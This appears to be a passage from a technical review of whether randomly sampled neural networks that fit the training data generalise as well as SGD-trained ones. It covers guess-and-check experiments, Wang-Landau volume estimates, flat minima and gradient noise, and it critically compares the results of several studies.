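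The gap closes as α grows. More examples shrink the set of perfect fits, and earlier bounds that Chen and El Alaoui cite show that the best and worst of these fits converge to the same performance. For the logistic model, other work they cite proves that the convex program's overlap scales as √α when κ is very negative. A random fit's overlap is at most proportional to α for any κ up to zero, so it is much smaller than the convex program's when α is small.

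### How strong the signal must be

The two studies agree that the errors of random perfect fits concentrate around one value. They differ on whether that value is good, and the reason is an assumption in the theory that Theisen and colleagues gave to explain their measurements. Scale every input to unit length and multiply it by its label. Their theory assumes that any two of the resulting vectors have the same positive inner product ρ. It then gives a typical error of

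(1 − ρ)/(nρ)

The Gaussian mixture satisfies this assumption only if the signal grows with the dimension. Before scaling, the inner product of two label-times-input vectors has mean s and standard deviation √(d + 2s). Theisen and colleagues used √s = 2 or 5 in their simulations. With √s = 2 and 1,000 dimensions, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 32, so about 45 per cent of the inner products are negative. The inner products would all be nearly equal only if s were much larger than √d. Chen and El Alaoui identify this as the hidden condition behind the claim that most perfect fits are close to the best possible.

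Replacing ρ with its average value, s/(d + s), turns the formula for the typical error into 1/(αs). For α = 0.1 and s = 4, this gives 2.5, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also requires nρ to grow without limit, whereas for the mixture nρ is about αs, which stays constant when α and s are fixed.

The equations for the Gaussian mixture show how the typical fit improves as the signal gets stronger. The table below uses α = 0.1, which we assume is below the theorem's threshold.

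| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Typical perfect fit | Average of label times input | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 38% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 40% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 20% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

The average mislabels at most about 0.05 per cent of the training examples in these cases, so in 3,000 dimensions it is usually a perfect fit. At s = 25, a random perfect fit does much better than guessing but makes more than 10,000 times as many errors as the average does.

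Theisen and colleagues measured the errors on images directly, so those results do not depend on the equal-correlation assumption. Handwritten 0s and 1s differ strongly in many pixels, and with 350 images and 784 pixels, α is about 0.45. The typical error can be low on such a task and still be high when the signal is weak and examples are few.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies how width and depth affect a random fit in matrix factorisation, which a linear classifier cannot show because it has no hidden layers. The training data are n weighted sums of the entries of an unknown low-rank matrix W*. The model estimates W* with a product of weight matrices, which may have an activation function between its factors. It generalises if it has low squared error on weighted sums that the training data leave undetermined.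 Guess and check draws weights at random and accepts the first draw whose training loss is below a fixed tolerance.

Width changes how well three entries of a 2×2 matrix predict the fourth. With one hidden unit and no activation function, each entry is the product of a row number and a column number. If the top row is (2, 4) and the lower left entry is 3, the lower right entry must be 3 × 4/2 = 6. With k hidden units, each entry is a sum of k such products. If the row and column numbers are random, the entries behave more and more like independent Gaussian numbers as k grows, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth.

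The paper proves that guess and check gets worse with width for this reason. In the limit of infinite width, its chance of a low error on the undetermined part equals that of a single random draw that ignores the training data. With Gaussian weights, the two chances differ by at most order 1/√k. The theorem holds for any fixed depth if the weights are independent, symmetrically distributed and scaled by layer width in the usual way. The activation function must also be antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. This includes tanh, sine and linear activations, but not ReLU.

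Gradient descent can succeed where guess and check fails. For two layers without an activation function, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees that gradient descent reaches a low error with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (the restricted isometry property). Training must also start from very small random weights, whose variance shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5). The theorem about guess and check keeps the variance fixed apart from the usual scaling, so the two results differ in both the algorithm and the scale of the random weights.

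Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others, so the product comes close to rank one. The paper proves that if W* has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise is at most of order one over the depth. The theorem assumes the restricted isometry property, Gaussian weights and no activation function. It also rescales the weights so that every random product has norm 1, the same as W*. The base measure of a deep network therefore matches the target in both rank and size. The theorem does not cover targets of higher rank, for which a preference for rank one has no obvious benefit.

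The experiments used 5×5 matrices with a target of rank one and 15 measurements. A 5×5 matrix has 25 free entries, so the measurements leave 10 directions undetermined, but a rank-one matrix has only 9 degrees of freedom. The researchers ran eight trials for each setting with linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations. As two-layer networks got wider, the median error of guess and check rose to the level of a random draw. In networks of width five, its error fell as depth increased to ten layers and approached that of gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less so in the wide networks with leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers. The researchers also tried ordinary ReLU, but it set so many matrix entries to zero that guess and check took too long to find a fit.

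The result about width also assumes that the tolerance stays fixed as the width grows. For any given width, a small enough tolerance might still make guess and check generalise well, and the paper rules this out only under stricter assumptions.

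## How do randomly sampled networks compare with trained ones?

No formula gives the true error of a typical perfect fit for a neural network on real images, so researchers have to measure it. The most direct way is to find many perfect fits by guess and check, then compare their test accuracy with that of trained networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this on small image tasks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) and reported that the networks found by guessing were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

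Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this result. They suggested that a network's bias may come from "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". Scherlis and Belrose quote this suggestion in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), where they measure the volume around a single trained network.

### Guess and check on two-class tasks

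Chiang's slides for a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe experiments with LeNet, a network with more than 10,000 weights. Each task used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a training set of 2 to 32 images. Guess and check drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The same network could fit the training images while mislabelling 10,000 test images, so fitting the training set did not guarantee high test accuracy.

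The training sets were small because guess and check slows sharply as examples are added. A function that labels images at random matches 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion draws. With ten classes, it matches 30 labels about once in 10³⁰ draws.

Chiang and colleagues scaled each layer's weights to a standard size and recalculated the training loss. They then compared the two methods within narrow ranges of loss, or bins, rather than by their plain averages. After this scaling, a lower loss means the network classifies the training images correctly by a wider margin. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses.

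The result therefore shows that trained networks resemble random perfect fits with similar normalised losses, and these fits are not typical. Gradient descent tends to increase the margin, so comparing the two at equal loss removes one of the main ways training could do better than a random draw.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries weights near the best ones found so far. Both gave accuracies similar to SGD's, which suggests that gradients are not essential for generalisation. However, neither search picks uniformly among perfect fits, and according to the slides, these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

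Martinetz and Martinetz applied guess and check to two much larger networks, VGG19 (a convolutional network with 140 million weights) and ResNet18 (11.2 million weights). The task was to tell motorbikes from aeroplanes in 798 photographs from the Caltech101 collection. For each training-set size they collected 100 random perfect fits, which took several million draws for the larger sets. With ten training images per class, the perfect fits from VGG19 had a mean test accuracy of 75 per cent. ResNet18 was less accurate and needed more draws, although it has less than a tenth of the weights.

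In an earlier experiment by Linse and Martinetz, VGG19 trained with SGD reached up to 95 per cent accuracy with 20 images per class and did better than ResNet18. Martinetz and Martinetz argue that a rough extrapolation of the random fits to 20 images per class gives accuracy in the same range. But this would require the error to fall from 25 to 5 per cent when the data doubles. On the learning curve that Martinetz and colleagues later fitted to trained networks, doubling the data at most halves the error, which would leave at least 12.5 per cent. The results for the random fits show that very large networks sampled this way can generalise from a few images, but not that they match networks trained with SGD.

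### Comparing whole distributions over functions

Two methods can have the same average accuracy and still find different classifiers. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compares how often SGD reaches each function with that function's probability under Bayesian sampling. If the Bayesian sampler rejects every function that makes a training mistake and treats all others as equally compatible with the data, its draws are typical classifiers with zero training error. If the two probabilities matched for every function, training would behave like a random draw from the Bayesian sampler.

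Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler and that the optimiser is not the main source of the bias towards good solutions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this conclusion requires infinitely wide networks. In that limit, a random network's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so the Bayesian probabilities are much easier to estimate. The approximation may fail for practical networks, and using it could obscure a width-dependent difference between SGD and random sampling.

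### Starting weights and early stopping

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiments and found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and found another 2,000 by guess and check. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the work by Chiang and colleagues, its mean test accuracy was 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, so the random networks made more than four times as many errors as the trained ones.

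The layer sizes show how large the difference in starting weights is. If each unit in a layer has m inputs, Kaiming initialisation usually gives the weights a variance of 2/m. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 1/3, which is larger by a factor of m/6. In the five layers of a full-size LeNet for MNIST, m is 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84. Multiplying the five factors and taking the square root gives

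√(25 × 150 × 256 × 120 × 84 / 6⁵) ≈ 1,100

If bias terms are ignored, the wider range therefore makes every score about 1,100 times as large. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks roughly as e^(−s) for a training score s, so it almost vanishes once all the labels are right. SGD then stops near the first perfect fit it reaches. Guess and check is unaffected, because rescaling a layer does not change any predicted labels.

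In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found. All of them fitted the training images perfectly, so SGD could only move them to other perfect fits, perhaps leaving zero training error temporarily on the way. Their mean test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 per cent, and almost every network improved. If SGD were equally likely to reach any perfect fit, the mean would have stayed about the same. Accurate perfect fits must therefore be uncommon in this setting, and SGD is strongly biased towards them.

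The larger margins explain some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it. After one epoch of training from Kaiming initialisation, the trained networks had normalised losses similar to the random networks' but were still more accurate within the same loss bins.

### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that random perfect fits become more accurate as networks get wider. Peleg and Hein traced this to how the loss was normalised. Chiang and colleagues divided each score by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can grow with width even if the layers stretch their inputs no further. For example, the k × k identity matrix leaves every input unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is √k. A wide network may therefore need a larger real margin than a narrow one to fall in the same loss bin, which makes wide networks look better within a bin.

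Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by the highest rate at which they changed with the input, measured across all training and test images. With this normalisation, random fits in a fixed loss bin became less accurate as the networks got wider, the opposite of the earlier finding. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not depend on the normalisation.

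The LeNets used for MNIST varied in width, from 269 to 43,746 weights. Each method produced 100 perfect fits on each of four training sets at every training-set size, up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. The networks trained with SGD became more accurate as they got wider. The accuracy of random fits hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random draw fits the training images stayed constant. The results were similar for a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

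Width therefore changed which perfect fits SGD found but did not make typical perfect fits more accurate. The narrowest network also had accurate weight settings, since SGD found some when Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, though not when they used only a few.

Depth affected random sampling and SGD similarly. Peleg and Hein removed layers from a narrow LeNet, taking it from five layers and 4,753 weights to two layers and 198 weights. Random draws of deeper networks were less likely to fit the training data, and those that did fit were less accurate. SGD also became less accurate with depth on harder pairs of classes, while its accuracy on 0s and 7s stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful when more data are available. In matrix factorisation, by contrast, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*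 proves that depth helps random fits and width harms them.

The trends for width and depth continued when Peleg and Hein used 128 images of 0s and 7s. Random labelling would fit that many images only once in about 3 × 10³⁸ draws, so guess and check can succeed only because random LeNets separate these two digits far more often than chance. For most tasks, guess and check is not feasible with training sets this large. Extending the comparison to ten classes requires a method that does not depend on randomly drawing a network that fits the training set.

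### Measuring volume with a random walk

Density-of-states methods come from physics, where they count how many arrangements of a system have each energy. For a neural network, they estimate g(A, Q), the volume of weight space with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each of the network's N weights is either +1 or −1, g(A, Q) is the number of weight settings with those accuracies, and its sum over all A and Q is 2^N. Among networks with 100 per cent training accuracy, the typical test accuracy is the value of Q at which g is largest.

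The Wang-Landau algorithm, introduced in 2001, estimates g with a random walk through weight space. It divides the possible accuracies into cells, one for each combination of A and Q. At the start, every cell has an estimated g of 1 and a visit count of zero. Pakman and colleagues describe each step for a network with binary weights:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Calculate the training and test accuracy of the changed network, A′ and Q′.
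3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above one. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimated g of the current cell by a factor f, and add one to its visit count.

The factor f starts at e, about 2.72. Once all the cells have similar visit counts, the algorithm resets the counts to zero and replaces f with √f, which makes later corrections smaller. A common criterion for similarity is that the lowest count exceeds 80 per cent of the average. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of f had fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

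An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time in the largest cells. In this walk, each visit to a cell raises the estimate of its size and makes a return less likely. For fixed estimates, the walk visits each cell in proportion to its true size divided by its estimated size, so the visits even out when the estimates are proportional to the true sizes.

This lets the algorithm measure extremely small volumes. With f = e, each visit adds 1 to the logarithm of a cell's estimate. If one cell is 10³⁰⁰ times as large as another, ln(10³⁰⁰), or about 690, extra visits are enough to correct the estimates. Guess and check would need around 10³⁰⁰ draws to find the smaller cell once. The walk still has to find a path between the cells, which can take a very long time.

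The walk uses the test labels, so it is a method for measuring volumes, not for training a network. It gives relative volumes, which are enough to find the typical test accuracy.

### Typical networks at low training loss

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an early application to neural networks, used a small fully connected network to separate two spirals of points. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume. Typical networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks had higher accuracy.

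Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to larger networks and more tasks. For all but the smallest tasks, they replaced the walk's single-weight steps with a molecular simulation, which treats each weight as an atom's position and the training loss as energy, and moves all the weights at once. They then compared the typical network at each level of training loss with networks trained with SGD to the same level.

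| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much more accurate |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST, ten digits | 250 | 362 | 76% accurate against 68%, at a training loss of 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | More accurate |
| Electrical properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |

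For the polymers, Yang and colleagues adjusted only the final layers, which sat on top of a pretrained language model for chemical formulas. They tuned SGD's learning rate and batch size for every task. They call the typical network's lead the "high-entropy advantage". *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, again concludes that high-entropy networks generally outperform those trained with SGD.

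An independent simulation supports the MNIST result. Yang and colleagues simulated the 362-weight network at a constant low temperature, and its test accuracy slowly rose towards the predicted 76 per cent. The training loss was also falling, which could have explained the improvement, so they looked only at moments when the loss was between 0.04 and 0.041. The test accuracy still rose with time.

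However, a typical network at low training loss differs from a typical perfect fit. Yang and colleagues kept each weight in the simulation between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width. With weights bounded this way, a network can reach a very low loss only if it gets most training examples right by a clear margin. A perfect fit to ten classes only needs the correct class to have the highest score, so its loss can be almost ln 10, or about 2.3. An average loss of 0.04 requires a much clearer margin on most images, although it still allows up to 14 mistakes in 250.

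Requiring a low loss while limiting the size of the weights is a form of explicit regularisation, as in the margin problem for linear classifiers. The comparison also resembles the one Chiang and colleagues made within loss bins. It shows that a random network chosen under this restriction can beat SGD at the same loss, but not that SGD does worse than a uniform draw from all perfect fits.

The typical network's advantage also shrinks as networks get wider. In a regression task with 250 points on a spiral pattern, Yang and colleagues widened two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units each, which raised the number of weights from about 1,000 to over a million. They used Adam for this task because SGD performed much worse. The advantage had disappeared at 1,000 units. They found a similar trend for house prices, MNIST and polymers.

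The lead can be larger on tasks that show grokking, or delayed generalisation. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass, with the network stuck at weights that do not generalise. A new optimiser based on the Wang-Landau method removed the delay and found accurate networks with large norms. A small norm may therefore help networks generalise on these tasks, but it may not be necessary.

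### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Peleg and Hein found that SGD was much better than random sampling, while Yang and colleagues usually found the reverse. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training set size. They tested this with the Wang-Landau algorithm on balanced training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The networks had binary weights, so each setting of +1s and −1s was equally likely.

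Their base model had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights in total. A deeper model added another convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that updates continuous weights but uses only their signs to make predictions. They used the Adam optimiser, with either the full training set or a small batch at each step.

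The table compares random perfect fits with networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, for the base model. The last column is the random fits' error rate divided by the trained networks' error rate.

| Data | Training images | Random perfect fit, accuracy | Gradient descent, accuracy | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
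| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

For all three networks and both datasets, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but it did not always fall steadily. For the deeper model on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data are added.

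The ratio of error rates supports this conclusion on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST. Both methods make fewer errors as data are added, so the gap would shrink even if random fits always made twice as many errors as trained networks. In the noiseless teacher perceptron, for example, a random fit makes about 25 per cent more errors than the max-margin classifier when α is large, even though the gap between them goes to zero as α grows. For full-batch gradient descent, the ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, and lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

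The result on MNIST also depends on the training method. With small batches, the base model's accuracy was 55.9 per cent at 30 images and 81.7 per cent at 600. The ratio of error rates then falls from about 1.6 to 1.4. But this model's small-batch results had a spread of 4 to 8 points between runs around each MNIST average, so these ratios are less certain.

For every network and dataset, networks trained on 300 images were more accurate than randomly sampled networks that fit twice as many images perfectly, whether training used full or small batches. For the base model on MNIST, full-batch training on 300 images gave 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.0 per cent for randomly sampled networks that fit 600 images perfectly.

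Pakman and colleagues also found that the test accuracies of perfect fits became more concentrated around the typical value as the training set grew, so an accuracy 5 points above the typical value is rarer among perfect fits to 600 images than among perfect fits to 30. The networks that training finds may therefore remain very unusual even if the gap between their accuracy and the typical value shrinks.

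Data size alone does not explain why Yang and colleagues obtained different results. On the spirals, they found that typical networks did better with 40 training examples, though that may be plenty for a task with two input coordinates. Their MNIST result is harder to explain by data size, because they used 250 images, which is within the range that Pakman and colleagues studied. Typical networks beat SGD by 8 points in that experiment, whereas Pakman and colleagues found that with 300 images, random fits trailed full-batch gradient descent by 8 to 17 points, depending on the network.

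The networks and selection rules also differed. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, about 200 times fewer than the base model. Peleg and Hein found that SGD benefits from width while random sampling does not, and the high-entropy advantage shrinks as networks get wider, so random sampling may do relatively better in very narrow networks. Yang and colleagues selected networks by training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network with zero training error. An experiment that varied width, data size and the selection rule separately could show how much each contributes.

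The effect of width on the accuracy of random fits is also unsettled. Pakman and colleagues found that the wider model's random fits were more accurate than the base model's in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein mostly found no change. Extra depth sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

Binary weights limit how far the results apply to ordinary networks. All settings of +1s and −1s have the same norm, so the preference for small weights that affects many continuous networks has no effect on which one is chosen. Pakman and colleagues searched only a 10-point range of test accuracy around each peak, which they located by trial and error. The networks were small and the largest training set had 600 images, 1 per cent of the full MNIST training set, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

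## Do gradient noise and flat minima explain the difference?

Trained networks outperform random perfect fits in many of these comparisons. One possible reason is the max-margin bias of noiseless gradient descent, and another is the randomness of SGD. Each SGD step uses the gradient of a small batch, which equals the full gradient plus a random error called gradient noise. According to a popular explanation of deep learning, this noise drives the weights out of narrow minima of the training loss and into wide ones, where networks generalise better.

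### Noise that samples and noise that selects

Some kinds of noise would make training resemble a uniform draw. Langevin dynamics adds independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight at each step of gradient descent. With small steps and enough time, the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution, which is close to uniform choice at low temperature. Because the method needs a loss with a gradient, such as the logistic loss, it still gives more probability to fits with a clear margin than to fits that barely get the labels right. The base measure alone determines the relative probabilities of perfect fits with equal loss.

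Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use this distribution to bound true error. Write the Gibbs weight as exp(−bL), where L is the training error and b is the inverse temperature. Plot the average training error at every inverse temperature from 0 to b, and let A be the area under the curve. If a draw at b has zero training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most

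2[A + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

As b grows, A approaches ln(1/V), where V is the base measure of all perfect fits. The curve therefore measures how rare perfect fits are, and computing it avoids the long search that guess and check requires. For n = 2,000, δ = 0.01 and A = 200, the bound is 21 per cent. With random two-class labels, A rises towards at least n ln 2, about 1,386, and the bound exceeds one, as it should. Existing theory cannot guarantee that practical Langevin training gets close enough to the Gibbs distribution, so Maurer and colleagues calibrated their estimates with random labels. The calibrated bounds were close to the test errors on three image datasets.

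SGD noise tends to be stronger in directions with higher curvature, unlike Langevin noise, which is equally strong in all directions. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is hθ²/2, where h is the curvature and θ the distance from the minimum. If the noise in that direction has strength c, the variance of θ settles at c/h. When c is the same in every direction, as with Langevin noise, the density is proportional to exp(−loss/c), which is the Gibbs distribution. If c is instead exactly proportional to h, the variance is the same in every direction and the density no longer depends on the loss alone. A direction with 100 times the curvature then adds 100 times as much to the average loss, whereas under Langevin noise all directions add the same amount.

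Sharp minima are therefore harder for SGD to stay in. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, concludes that this makes SGD noise better than isotropic noise at selecting flat solutions. But SGD noise also depends on the current weights, and it nearly vanishes once the network fits every example with a clear margin, so the weights stop moving. Langevin noise would keep them moving among the perfect fits.

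### Flat minima and large basins

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Its basin is the surrounding region where the loss stays below a chosen cutoff, and its local volume is the size of that region.

Flatness could be related to accuracy in two ways. A flat minimum needs less numerical precision to store, so it has a shorter description. It also tends to have a wide margin, because changing the weights shifts the decision boundary, and the training examples keep their predicted labels only if they are far enough from the boundary.

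*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) argues that training finds flat minima because their basins are much larger than those of sharp minima. In a network with a million weights, a basin that is 1 per cent wider than another in every direction has about 10^4,321 times the volume. A search that is even roughly random would almost never land in the smaller one.

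To test this, Huang and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly. They did this by poisoning the loss, which meant adding a term that rewards a network for mislabelling a second set of images from the same source. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 97.1 per cent and a poisoned one 28.2 per cent, although both labelled every training image correctly. They then measured how far the weights could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss passed the cutoff. The good basins had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the bad ones. A difference in width of only 9 per cent would produce that ratio in a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet18 they used on CIFAR-10.

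On a toy problem with two intertwined spirals, they also started poisoned training from points along SGD's path and found bad minima close to each one. An algorithm that searches for bad minima can therefore reach them easily, and the small size of their basins plausibly explains why ordinary training misses them.

### Starting SGD in the wrong place

SGD can also reach perfect fits that generalise poorly on the ordinary loss. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then continued from its weights, training on the original images with correct labels. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in every case.

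| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With an ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD hardly moved from the bad start, a network that had memorised noise. It travelled about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start, and stopped at the first perfect fit it reached. Gradient noise from batches of 128 images was not enough to move it to a larger basin.

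Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had assumed, because it changes the path of training long before the network fits the data. The results with the penalty and the augmented images support this. But momentum alone removed almost the whole gap without adding a penalty to the objective, so part of the improvement comes from how the optimiser moves.

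The experiment rules out one strong form of the volume hypothesis, that training samples perfect fits in proportion to their volume. If training did this, its starting point would not matter. The experiment does not rule out a weaker form, in which the chance that random starting weights fall in a basin is proportional to the basin's size, and SGD then descends within that basin.

### Training without gradient noise

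If gradient noise were essential, removing it should reduce accuracy in a way that no other change to training could reverse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step. All the runs in the table used data augmentation and weight decay.

| Method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
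|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. With the same number of passes through the data, the full-batch network took 300 steps instead of 117,000 and did not train well. Limiting the gradient's length brought its training loss close to SGD's, but it still made about 6 errors per 100 images, compared with about 4 for SGD. This smaller gap is what a preference among good fits might explain.

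The gradient penalty closed it. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with step size τ behaves approximately like gradient descent on the loss plus τ/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. That average splits into two parts:

mean of ‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + mean of ‖g_B − g‖²

Here g_B is the gradient of one batch and g is the full gradient. At a minimum g is zero, which leaves only the variance of the gradient noise. SGD therefore acts as if it penalised points where the gradient noise is large. Geiping and colleagues added that penalty explicitly, computing it over fixed batches to avoid randomness. Adding it to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already applies the same penalty implicitly.

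The remaining randomness came from data augmentation. When a fixed dataset ten times as large replaced the augmentation, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy and SGD 95.20 per cent. Gradient noise is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this task, although the preference it normally produces may still matter. The kind of noise also matters, since adding simple random noise to the full gradient in the original 300-step setting gave 61 per cent for one type and 79 per cent for another, far below SGD.

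### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that many measures of flatness depend on which weights a network uses to represent a function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 100 and dividing the next layer's by 100 leaves every output unchanged but can make the minimum look extremely sharp.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its output is uvx, and it is trained on a single input of 1 with a target of 1, so the loss is (uv − 1)²/2. The steepest curvature of the loss is 2 at u = v = 1, and about 10,000 at u = 100 and v = 0.01. Both pairs of weights give the same predictions for every input, so curvature alone cannot determine true error.

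Volume is less sensitive to this rescaling. Stretching u by 100 and shrinking v by 100 preserves areas, so in this model the rescaled region is as large as the original. However, the weights with a loss below the cutoff form a strip that runs along the curve uv = 1 forever, and its area is infinite. Researchers have responded by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights it changes, as Huang and colleagues did, or by measuring volume under the Gaussian distribution that initialises the network, which keeps the volume finite.

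Even with a scaled measure, sharper minima can be more accurate. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on different amounts of data, measuring all their basins in the loss landscape of the smallest dataset. Networks trained on 60 MNIST images reached about 67 per cent test accuracy, and those trained on all 60,000 reached about 98 per cent. Both fit the 60 images, but the more accurate networks had much smaller basins. Extra data constrains the weights further, so a network that fits all of it has less room to vary, even when we measure the loss on only 60 of the images.

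Adding mislabelled images shrank the basins further, and a number equal to about 3 per cent of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference. Most sharp minima therefore seem bad, though a few are excellent.

The relation between flatness and accuracy depends on what the experimenter varies. With the data fixed, smaller batches gave both larger basins and higher accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimisation, which minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. In modular addition the relation reversed, and basins shrank steadily during the long training in which the network learned to generalise, apparently because a simple rule can require precise weights.

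These results are more consistent with the claim that training favours large basins than with the claim that large basins hold the most accurate networks. With 60 images, training settles in a large basin even though other, more accurate networks also fit the data.

### Dense regions that a uniform draw misses

Statistical physicists use a different measure of flatness, local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of perfect fits within a given distance of a classifier. It is easiest to define for a linear classifier whose d weights are each +1 or −1, where distance is the number of weights that differ.

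Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that for random inputs and labels almost every perfect fit of this kind is isolated. At any fixed α = n/d, all but a share e^(−c√d) of the perfect fits have no other perfect fit within δd weight flips, where c and δ are positive constants. This is because about √d training examples lie so close to the decision boundary that flipping one weight has a fixed chance of misclassifying each. A classifier one flip away is therefore also a perfect fit with probability about e^(−c√d), and there are only d such classifiers. Flipping k weights lowers the probability to about e^(−c√(dk)), which outweighs the growing number of ways to choose those weights as long as k is a small fraction of d.

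Simple algorithms solve the problem, even though isolated solutions should be hard to find. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, used a calculation from physics to explain this. They found that rare regions dense with solutions exist alongside the isolated ones, and that the algorithms end up in these regions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved for small α that a rare connected cluster stretches across almost the whole weight space and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it.

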